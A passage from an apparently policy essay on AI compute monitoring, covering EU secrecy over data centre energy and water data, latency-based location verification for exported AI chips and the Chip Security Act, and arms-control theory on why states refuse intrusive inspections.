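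Technology companies had asked for this clause. The Commission's first draft, in December 2023, said only that it would publish the data in aggregated form. Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then proposed identical wording to make each site's data confidential, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026). The final text used that wording almost unchanged. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. However, the Commission received more than a hundred submissions while preparing the regulation, and rejected other changes that both Microsoft and DigitalEurope wanted, according to *The EU Data Centre Regulation* by Landmark Chambers, a group of British barristers.

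Microsoft gave commercial and security reasons for confidentiality, which Landmark Chambers quote at length. It said that figures on electricity and data traffic would show competitors which markets were growing and where to invest. It also said that an attacker who knew a site's total bandwidth could work out how much traffic would overwhelm it, and could use detailed traffic data to see whether an attack was working. Microsoft also worried about discreet sites that hold government data. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, DigitalEurope warned that competitors and campaign groups could obtain the records through access requests.

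Some of these fears are reasonable, but they apply to some figures much more than others. If a site's computing equipment used 219 gigawatt-hours in a year, it drew an average of 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 H100s. For a large site, a competitor could already make a similar estimate from permits and satellite images, and the annual figure wouldn't show whose models were running or when a training run began. Article 5(5) gives energy and traffic data the same protection, although traffic data is more sensitive because it helps show whether a site is serving users and could help someone attack the site.

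People close to the Commission gave Schmidt and Joyner another reason for secrecy, that operators might stop reporting if they expected publication. However, reporting is compulsory, and even with the secrecy clause only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770 sites, had reported. The Commission considered only 80% of the data accurate and reliable. Secrecy clearly hasn't solved the compliance problem, though publication might have made it worse.

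#### The legal objections

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause might break EU transparency rules. Their main concern was the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. The treaty allows governments to protect legitimate commercial secrets, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and weigh it against the public interest. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the treaty, could not recall a comparable case in two decades.

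Barristers at Landmark Chambers identify two precedents against blanket confidentiality. In case C-266/09, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that authorities must weigh the interests for and against disclosure in each individual case. Legislators may set criteria to help them, but can't do the weighing in advance. In a separate case, Slovakia's nuclear regulator had declared whole categories of information confidential. The Aarhus Convention's compliance committee found that this broke the treaty because officials had no discretion to release any of it.

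In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities that they were "obliged to keep confidential" all data on individual sites, which suggests that they had no discretion either. The Commission relied only on commercial confidentiality, although the treaty has a separate exception for public security, so Microsoft's security arguments are less useful for defending the clause.

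AlgorithmWatch also objects that the regulation contradicts the law it is supposed to implement. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 required governments to make data centres publish their information unless trade secrets or confidentiality rules protected it. Article 5(5) of the regulation made confidentiality the general rule instead of the exception.

#### What has happened since

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, asking her to delete "Microsoft's amendment" (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The Commission was already revising the regulation to introduce a public rating label for each data centre. Its March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (European Commission, 2026), kept the secrecy clause but exempted whatever appears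 on the label. The draft also dropped traffic figures from the reporting duty and excused sites used only for defence or civil protection. These changes would remove much of the security case for secrecy, because the database would no longer contain the data most useful to an attacker.

The Commission adopted the rating scheme on 21 September. Parliament and the national governments then had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026) urged people to ask their representatives to object, mainly because of Article 5(5). The first labels are due in August 2027.

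Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* explains that the label grades a site from A to G on two ratios: its total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, and the litres of water it takes in per kilowatt-hour of computing. For water, an A means no more than 0.10 litres and a G means more than 1.00. These ratios don't show a site's size. Over a year, a site whose equipment draws 100 megawatts could use 87.6 million litres and still get an A, while a one-megawatt site could get a G for using 8.8 million. Grading by ratio is a good way to hide computing capacity from competitors, but a town that is short of water needs to know how much a site uses in total.

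Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, asked for the full data in all 27 member states (Lighthouse Reports, *Data Centre Silence*, 2026). In late September it complained to the Aarhus committee, which was due to decide in November whether to admit the case (Stanciuc, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use*, 2026). The Commission's published totals for 2025 were 20.7 terawatt-hours of electricity, about as much as Croatia uses, and more than 8 million cubic metres of water. Many sites are missing from these totals, so the real figures are probably higher.

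### Separating real secrets from convenient ones

A company that wants to keep a fact secret could be required to explain what specific harm disclosure would cause, who would use the fact and how, and why they couldn't already find it out. Microsoft's argument about bandwidth comes close to meeting this standard, but its argument about annual electricity use is much weaker for large sites. The *Argus Leader* test depends mainly on whether the company usually keeps such facts private, which rewards the most secretive companies. Under a harm test, a detailed explanation may reveal the secret, so companies would sometimes have to give it in private.

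Many secrets need protecting only for a limited time. The Federal Reserve publishes the names of banks that borrow from its emergency lending window about two years later, when the news is unlikely to start a run on the bank. A regulator could likewise keep the dates of a training run secret until the model's release, then publish them. That would settle much of the conflict that Belfield leaves open, at least for facts that become less sensitive over time. Descriptions of security measures or military sites may stay dangerous to publish for much longer.

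Totals can protect individual companies, but only if no company dominates them. Statistical offices have a test for this. Let T be the total, x₁ the largest company's figure and x₂ the second largest. The office withholds the total if the other companies' figures are too small to stop the second company from working out the largest by subtraction:

$$T - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100}\,x_1$$

Suppose p is 10, the largest company uses 300 gigawatt-hours, the second uses 180 and all the others together use 20. The second company can subtract its own 180 from the total of 500 and get 320, which is less than 7% above the largest company's true figure. The office would withhold this total, because 20 is less than 10% of 300. If the others together used 100 instead, the same subtraction would give 400, a third too high, and the office could publish the total. Few totals for frontier training would pass,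 because so few companies train frontier models.

Someone other than the company and the regulator also needs to check secrecy claims. American judges can read disputed records in private and require an agency to justify each redaction, but only after someone sues. With METR's report, Anthropic alone decided what to remove. A standing reviewer could compare a sample of redacted documents with the originals, which SB 53 requires developers to keep. To limit the risk of a leak, the reviewer could read the originals at the company's offices and take no copies. Publishing how often the reviewer rejected each company's claims would give companies a reason to redact less.

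## Chip location tracking when the monitoring state is a rival

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is in the country or site where it is supposed to be. Foreign buyers of American chips can object that it gives their data to the US government. An American developer can sue that government over a careless disclosure, but a data centre operator in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai has much less recourse. For a Chinese operator, the US government is also the rival, so the data can do harm without anyone stealing it.

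The US government wants such checks because of smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

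### How a ping sets a maximum distance

Satellite positioning is the obvious method, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and that a smuggler could fake them. Many proposals use network delay instead. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, exchanges messages with the chip:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number, signed so that the chip can tell who is asking, and starts a clock.
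2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer stored inside it, and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
4. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance.

With t for the round-trip time and v for the speed of the signal, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, the limit is

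$$d_{\max} = \frac{t}{2} \times v = \frac{10\ \text{ms}}{2} \times 200\ \text{km/ms} = 1{,}000\ \text{km}$$

If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, a 10-millisecond reply rules out a chip in China, since even the island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 kilometres away. The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 kilometres, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay.

A smuggler can easily slow a reply down, but that only makes the chip look further away. Speeding it up is harder. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that private fibre and very fast links could make a chip seem to be somewhere else, and that an attacker who took over a landmark could falsify the timings. Fast links work best against a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so even a perfect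 chain of radio links would raise the limit in the example to only 1,500 kilometres.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that chips near the border of a controlled country would need unusually accurate location checks. For example, Hanoi is about 130 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need a reply from the chip within 1.3 milliseconds to rule China out. Using several landmarks helps because each reply time places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be inside all the circles.

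### What the log adds to the ping

Knowing that a chip is somewhere within a circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres is almost useless to a spy, because the circle covers more than three million square kilometres. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also says that the method doesn't give a chip's exact location or expose the data it is processing. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate the method "not invasive".

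Besides pinging chips, a working system needs a record of where each one ought to be. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry that ties chips to specific locations, partly to make evasion harder. The registry would therefore supply the exact address, and a ping would only confirm that it was plausible. If 20,000 keys registered to one building all reply, whoever runs the system learns how many chips the cluster there has.

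Repeated location checks also show when chips come online or go offline. Suppose an operator has registered 60,000 chips at a new site, and 5,000 of them start replying each week. Anyone who reads the log can predict that the cluster will take about twelve weeks to complete. If the whole site later goes silent for two days, the log will also show the outage.

The system would mostly collect accurate locations for chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. Smugglers would contribute much less data, because a stolen chip can stay offline, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that pings reveal nothing while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. In those cases, investigators would have the missing reply as their lead.

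Better identification of chips would keep a map of their locations useful for longer. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel worry that someone with physical access could extract a chip's secret key, and propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of small quirks in its hardware. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A manufacturer could replace a chip's key when the chip changed owners, but the new owner presumably could do little to alter its fingerprint.

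#### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Usage telemetry would reveal the most, and Nvidia already has software that combines it with location. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (December 2025) reported that the company had privately demonstrated an optional update that could use a chip's confidential computing features to indicate which country it was in. Szkutak (2025), in *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl*, describes software that monitors computing performance and uses the delay between servers to infer an approximate location.

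Nvidia calls the product Fleet Intelligence. According to its announcement, customers install the software themselves to monitor power use, chip utilization, memory bandwidth, the health of links between chips, hot spots, software settings and errors. The readings go to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts, and they can't be used to change how a chip runs.

These readings are useful to a data centre manager, but they overlap with those that Rahman and Tajdari used to distinguish training from other work. A customer who chooses the software can weigh that risk against the benefits. If a government made the same package a condition of sale, a foreign buyer would have to continuously send an American company data about its computing. A location check needs only the key and the delay.

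### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. By July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed inspections, attestations, pings, or other methods the Commerce Secretary might approve. Only American companies and their subsidiaries could use attestations, and only for chips they still securely controlled.

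The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass. The committee's version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to choose a mechanism and require it on exported chips. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

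Prosecutors say smugglers have already exploited that weakness. A 2026 indictment accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegations, the smugglers put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to fool inspectors, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November. According to Newsroom America's summary, he said Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine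 asked for confirmation. Foster has an interest in promoting his bill, but the existence of Fleet Intelligence supports his account. Avellar and Grunewald also report a rudimentary working prototype for the H100.

Some companies support a law requiring AI chip location tracking. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter whose signatories included GeoComply, a firm that sells location-checking services and could get more business if the bill passes.

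In July 2026 *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Act would join the Senate's annual defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, and he approved it on 3 December. Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new duties for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the tracking duties have a good chance of becoming law.

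The same bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. In a chip-security amendment offered in June, Huizenga (2026) also asked for ways to verify whether anyone had illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip. Checking for illegal access takes much more information than checking a location, and Tech Policy Press argues that a chip's location means little unless you know who is using the machine. If regulators agree, they will have a reason to collect customer records as well as location pings.

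### What CSET concluded

CSET's September 2026 report assessed five ways of locating chips: physical inspections, mailing chips back for inspection, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes pings. It judged each method on whether outsiders could verify the result, how accurate the result was, how well the method resisted tampering and whether it could be repeated. Only physical inspections and pings met all four standards. The others fell short on tamper resistance, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

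The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. One of them told Tavenner that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET describes the cost of a ping system as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had earlier estimated that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run, figures that Avellar and Grunewald repeat. Spread over a million exported chips, the highest running cost is $12.50 per chip per year, which is trivial compared with the price of the chip. That figure does not include investigators' time or any harm from a leak.

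CSET expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but argues that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It favors letting companies try different methods before BIS settles on any.

To stop chips from disappearing as they pass between owners, CSET recommends that a single body, such as BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, know the intended location of every chip and report any that stray. At present nobody outside the buyers has such a list, because chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller. Creating one would help investigators more than any other change, but the list would also be the most valuable file for a rival to obtain.

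### China's complaint about the H20

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip with reduced performance designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The regulator said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It attributed this claim to unnamed American AI experts and also pointed to US lawmakers' calls for tracking (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia replied that its products had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. It added that there was no such thing as a good secret backdoor (Taipei Times, 2025). A White House official confirmed that the government was discussing better location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025).

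The argument combines several claims with very different support.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips can report roughly where they are | Strong for newer software: Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that Fleet Intelligence could indicate the country |
| The H20 contained a hidden tracker or shut-off | The reported complaint cited unnamed experts and no example of either in use; Nvidia denied it |
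| US authorities have secretly tracked AI chips | Two unnamed people told Reuters so, but about devices hidden in shipments, not a function of the chips |
| Washington may require a remote shut-off | One congressman has proposed something close to it; the Chip Security Act does not require it |

The regulator was partly right about what Nvidia could build, since the company had working location software within months. But customers choose whether to install that software, which makes it very different from a secret function in a chip they already own.

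The hidden trackers give buyers a better reason for suspicion. In August 2025, Reuters reported that U.S. authorities had used them only in selected shipments under investigation (Harapan Daily, *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*). The trackers were reportedly in the packaging and sometimes inside servers made by Dell and Super Micro (Crouse, 2025, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*). Nvidia responded, "We don’t install secret tracking devices in our products" (OODA Loop, *Nvidia*). Even if that is true, it doesn't rule out someone else adding a tracker after a server leaves the factory.

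The fear of a shut-off also has a basis in public statements. In 2025 Foster told Reuters he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up if they lacked a valid export licence. In November 2026 he said he would propose requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip would have to confirm its licence before it could connect. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters, says the Act forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring one. That wording would not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch, or Congress from requiring one later.

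Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that this did not appear to change when the United States allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China. A public security scare helps Chinese chipmakers and puts pressure on Nvidia to lobby against tracking. When the three chip measures moved towards the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Despite these other motives, the fear is still rational, because if the rules covered H200s sold lawfully in China, the United States could learn from a ping log how much of China's computing ran on them, and where.

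#### Countries in between

Most of the countries that tracking would affect are neither the United States nor China. Avellar and Grunewald name Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia as places with a high risk of diversion, where checks might start. A government there might be on good terms with the United States and still dislike a foreign agency holding an inventory of its data centres, especially if its own ministries rent space in them.

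The Semiconductor Industry Association warns that rushed mandates risk "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says location features could create security holes in allied countries' systems. Both are American organisations, and the association represents companies that would lose sales, so these warnings are only weak evidence of what buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf think. Still, a country that builds its AI industry on imported chips can't easily replace them if the terms of monitoring change after delivery.

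A military or intelligence data centre may have no internet connection, in which case it can't answer a ping. The Center for AI Safety notes that the Act would let such sites use on-site audits instead. These would keep the network closed, but they would bring outside auditors into the most secret sites.

### Who should receive the answer

Every location check has to tell somebody something, but designs differ a great deal in who that is.

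| Design | Who learns the location | A foreign buyer's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker runs the landmarks | The chip maker | American courts and agencies can demand the log |
| Exporting government runs them | The agency and whoever it shares with | The rival holds the full log |
| Certified third party runs them | The operator | The exporting government chooses and can replace it |
| Alarm only | The operator; the government hears of failures | False alarms, and the registry behind them |
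| Chips check one another | Nobody outside, as long as the group stays together | Little disclosure, but a whole group could move |
| Chip checks itself and stops if misplaced | Nobody | A foreign party decides where it may run |

Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers build the landmarks and keep the results, and that BIS periodically ask exporters or buyers to run a check. This keeps routine data away from the government but gives the manufacturer a commercial advantage. Amazon and Google design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and Nvidia would see from a ping log how quickly each company was switching on the Nvidia chips it had bought.

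CSET's certified third party would solve that conflict of interest between companies but not between states, because China will not see an operator as neutral if it needs BIS's approval to stay in business. Buyers would find an operator chosen jointly by the exporting and importing countries more credible. The United States would then worry that the importing country could tamper with the landmarks, and might insist on running some of its own across the border.

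An alarm-only system discloses less if few alarms are false. Suppose it checks 100,000 chips a day and network faults make 0.1% of checks fail. The government would receive 100 false alarms a day, each with a chip's identity and registered site. If the system reported only chips that failed two independent checks, the number would fall to one every ten days. However, faults often hit a whole building at once, so the failures wouldn't be independent, and a burst of alarms would reveal an outage. The operator could wait a few days before reporting, but this would give a smuggler more time before the government was alerted.

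Avellar and Grunewald also describe a check that needs no continuous log. BIS would pick a few serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. Each request would reveal little about the rest of the fleet, although BIS would still need a registry of owners. A suspicious government might refuse to reinstall a chip that had been left at a rival's embassy.

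Another design uses a local test instead of mapping where chips are. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm one another's presence. If someone removes a few, the others detect it, but nobody outside learns exactly where the group is. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to defeat the check.

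*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* mentions a chip that determines its own location and restricts its operation in a forbidden area. The chip would not have to report its location to anyone, so there may be no log to steal or subpoena. But it would contain the kind of remote restriction that China accused Nvidia of hiding in the H20, and a buyer would have to trust that nobody abroad could later change the forbidden area.

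## Why states refuse monitoring that exposes them

The United States can impose location checks on exported chips because foreign buyers have few other suppliers. It can't impose them on chips that China makes. To learn what Chinese developers do with those chips, it would need an agreement with Beijing, which would presumably want the same access to American data centres. Rival states have negotiated over inspecting each other's weapons for a century and have usually failed to agree.

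The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse inspections because an inspector who can confirm compliance also tends to see things that would help a rival in a war. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and two rivals that agreed to limit their arms could save much of their share without either becoming weaker relative to the other. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each expects the other to cheat, but that doesn't explain why a state won't let inspectors in to prove it isn't cheating.

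Agreements with inspections have become even rarer. According to Uppsala University (2026), states made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight.

### The two conditions for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A worries that state B will arm in secret. The two bargain over benefits worth 1 in each period, and both value next period's benefits at a fraction δ of this period's. Present and future benefits together are therefore worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 if δ is 0.9. In each period B can try to arm at a cost k, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ.

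B also chooses whether to be closed or open to monitoring. If B is closed, A has only its own spies and satellites, and detects an attempt to arm with probability τ_c. If B is open, A also has inspectors or reports from B, and the probability rises to τ_o.

Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm. A either tolerates this or responds with an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up, all of which count as costly conflict in the model. B stays closed because openness would help A in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out that B isn't hiding its intentions, since A already knows that B will arm.

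A deal without inspections is possible if and only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W_n - V_B) - k$$

The right-hand side is B's incentive to cheat. W_n is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, and V_B is what it would get if A caught it and the deal collapsed. B gains the difference between W_n and V_B only if the attempt succeeds, and only one period later, but it loses k whether or not the attempt succeeds.

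The left-hand side is what B stands to lose. S is the surplus, meaning the value that the deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict:

$$S = \frac{1}{1-\delta} - V_A - V_B$$

where V_A is what A would get if the deal collapsed. A can offer B at most S as a reward for complying. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious, or if it fails and A detects it. The square brackets contain the probability that one of these happens. The inequality sets a minimum probability of detection, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It is higher when B can arm quickly or would gain a lot by arming.

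Inspections replace τ_c with the larger τ_o, which makes cheating easier to deter. But they may also show A where to strike, whom to recruit or how weak B's other forces are. This raises W_A, the value A can expect from a conflict while B is open, and can lower B's. A deal with inspections has to meet a second condition, which after some rearranging is

$$W_A(\tau_o) + \left[\lambda W_n + (1-\lambda)V_c - \frac{k}{\delta}\right] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

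The term in square brackets is what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, where V_c is B's value if the first attempt fails. The deal must give A at least as much as it could gain by exploiting B's openness, and B at least as much as it could gain by closing again. If the two amounts add up to more than there is to share, one side will break the deal. This condition, the security requirement, limits how intrusive monitoring can be.

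In the model, if B's openness gave A no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. B could accept enough monitoring to make secret arming pointless.

### An example with no possible deal

Coe and Vaynman use only symbols, so the numbers in this example are invented. Let δ be 0.9 and let λ and k both be 0.1. States A and B have benefits worth 10 to share. In a conflict today, A would expect 5 and B 4.5, so fighting would destroy 0.5. If B had new weapons, it would expect 9 from a conflict. Under the model's rules, A would rather fight now than let B arm, so the surplus from a deal is the 0.5 that fighting would destroy.

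B's temptation to cheat is 0.9 × 0.1 × (9 − 4.5) − 0.1 = 0.305. If A's spies and satellites detect 20% of attempts, B's expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) × 0.5 = 0.126. Because this loss is smaller than the temptation, B would cheat, so a deal needs inspections.

Suppose each extra 10 percentage points of detection also shifts 0.1 from B's expected result in a conflict to A's. The first condition requires detection of at least 77%, but the second caps it at 36%, because it allows A's expected result to rise to 5.16 at most. No level of monitoring satisfies both, so the two sides end up in a conflict that leaves them worse off than a deal would have.

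| Shift towards A per 10 points of detection | Lowest rate that deters B | Highest rate that is safe for B | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77% | 36% | No |
| 0.03 | 67% | 74% | Yes, within a narrow range |
| 0.01 | 65% | 100% | Yes |

The only change from the top row to the bottom one is that inspections reveal less that is useful in a conflict, while each side's level of trust and ambition stays the same.

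### What governments refused, and what they accepted

Between the world wars, the great powers signed treaties limiting the size and number of their large warships. The treaties had no inspections and didn't need them, because battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country trained reserves who didn't appear in a count of its active troops.

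Britain refused to accept inspections of its own forces, even though both the British and the French thought that Allied supervision of Germany's disarmament after 1918 had worked. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. The minister in charge of the navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain worried about France finding out as well as Germany, because it had promised to defend France and the promise would mean little if the French saw how weak Britain was. The United States feared that inspections would show Japan the state of American defences in the Philippines.

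The same calculation appears in Cold War records. In 1951 the CIA compared the "collateral" information that each superpower would gain from inspecting the other, and recommended limits on inspections even though only inspections could prove Soviet compliance. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections, but the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials privately didn't want the inspections either, because they might expose details of US warheads.

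Satellites made a similar deal possible in 1972. The SALT I agreement relied on each side's own surveillance, and it limited silos and submarines instead of missiles, partly because satellites could count launchers but not the missiles inside them.

The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles needed inspections because the missiles moved around on trucks. The United States at first asked for access to any relevant site at any time. As a deal came closer, its officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. They nicknamed the proposal "Fruit Loops" because in theory it would have let the Soviets inspect a cereal plant. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring of one factory on each side. At the Soviet factory, an X-ray sensor could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one by the size of its second stage, without anyone opening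 the container.

In August 1986 the head of the Soviet General Staff objected to inspections of conventional forces because foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians overruled him. They had come to think that the generals were protecting themselves from embarrassment more than the country from attack. Secrecy claims about data centres are hard to assess for the same reason, because the people who know what an inspector would see often have their own reasons for keeping the inspector out.

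Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied, including the American confrontation with Iraq, account for almost 40% of world military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that their cases matter, but not that fear of exposure caused all of that spending, because some of these rivals might have armed anyway. The private documents are stronger evidence, since officials had little reason to invent such worries in memos to one another, although the Soviet side of the record is thin.

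### The case for domestic politics

Other scholars blame domestic politics. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that states agreed on verification when the important players, foreign and domestic, wanted a treaty and thought that workable checks would not be too burdensome. Gallagher accepts that adversarial verification creates pressure to cheat and spy, but opponents of arms control also deliberately made the problem worse by using arguments about verification to block a deal.

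In early 1963, during talks on banning nuclear tests, Soviet leader Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that neither figure came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections. Opponents of a full ban later pointed out that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. But how easily anyone could do this in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and the opponents chose the most alarming ones.

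Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes over verification are hard to settle only because inspections are dangerous. They interpret the quarrel between hawks and doves as a disagreement about how likely and how serious Soviet cheating would be. If inspections were safe, each government could end the dispute by accepting whatever level of monitoring its most suspicious faction demanded.

The reply works for hawks who would support a treaty once they felt sure of catching cheats. It is much weaker against people who want no treaty at all, because they can always point to another possible way to cheat and demand another inspection. Coe and Vaynman's own evidence includes such behaviour by the United States, which sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. The two explanations are fairly compatible, because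 inspections do expose secrets, and this gives opponents of a deal a respectable argument whatever their motives. Companies and ministries that dislike compute monitoring can make the same argument.

### Where AI clusters fit

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In 2023 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also studies arms control, proposed two variables to explain why. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A treaty needs closer monitoring when distinguishability is low. The second is integration, or how deeply the technology is tied to other military and economic activity. When integration is high, an inspector sees more that has nothing to do with the treaty.

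| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: deals rely on outside surveillance or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel plants: states tolerate intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: the "dead zone" |

The dead zone covers technologies for which a treaty would need intrusive inspections that states consider too revealing. Biological weapons also fall into this category, and the treaty that bans them still has no inspection system.

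Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so checking on one would mean intruding on military and economic secrets. Their argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on the competition to build AI that could match people at most valuable tasks. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes another difficulty. A model's weights and code give no outward physical sign of how it will behave, whereas a missile can be photographed and measured.

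That describes models well, but the clusters that train them are about as hard to hide as a battleship under construction. The telemetry experiments suggest that a monitor with access to the chips could usually distinguish training from other work, but could not tell whether the finished model would answer customers' questions or plan air strikes.

Whether monitors need to separate military from civilian work therefore depends on what an agreement limits. They do if it limits military AI, but not if it limits the size of training runs, whatever their purpose.

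Daley points out that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking the size of one training run could therefore learn about the cluster's other uses, including which buildings are used for national-security work.

An agreement on the size of training runs would put clusters in the same category as warships, on which states have made deals while keeping inspectors out or restricting where they go. An agreement on military uses would probably fail for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. Research from Uppsala University on past treaties supports a similar conclusion: rules that become stricter as AI becomes more capable are most feasible if they add mechanisms without making inspections more intrusive.

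States could reduce the mixing of declared training runs with secret work by moving those runs into separate buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so smaller ones would stay private. But if military sites were exempt, they would be the obvious place to hide a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that monitoring military data centres could create security risks, and that re-running part of a developer's work is far more invasive than installing cameras. It expects the dangers of AI to outweigh these drawbacks in most cases. That may be right for the world as a whole, but a government deciding whether to sign will consider its own exposure first.

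### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

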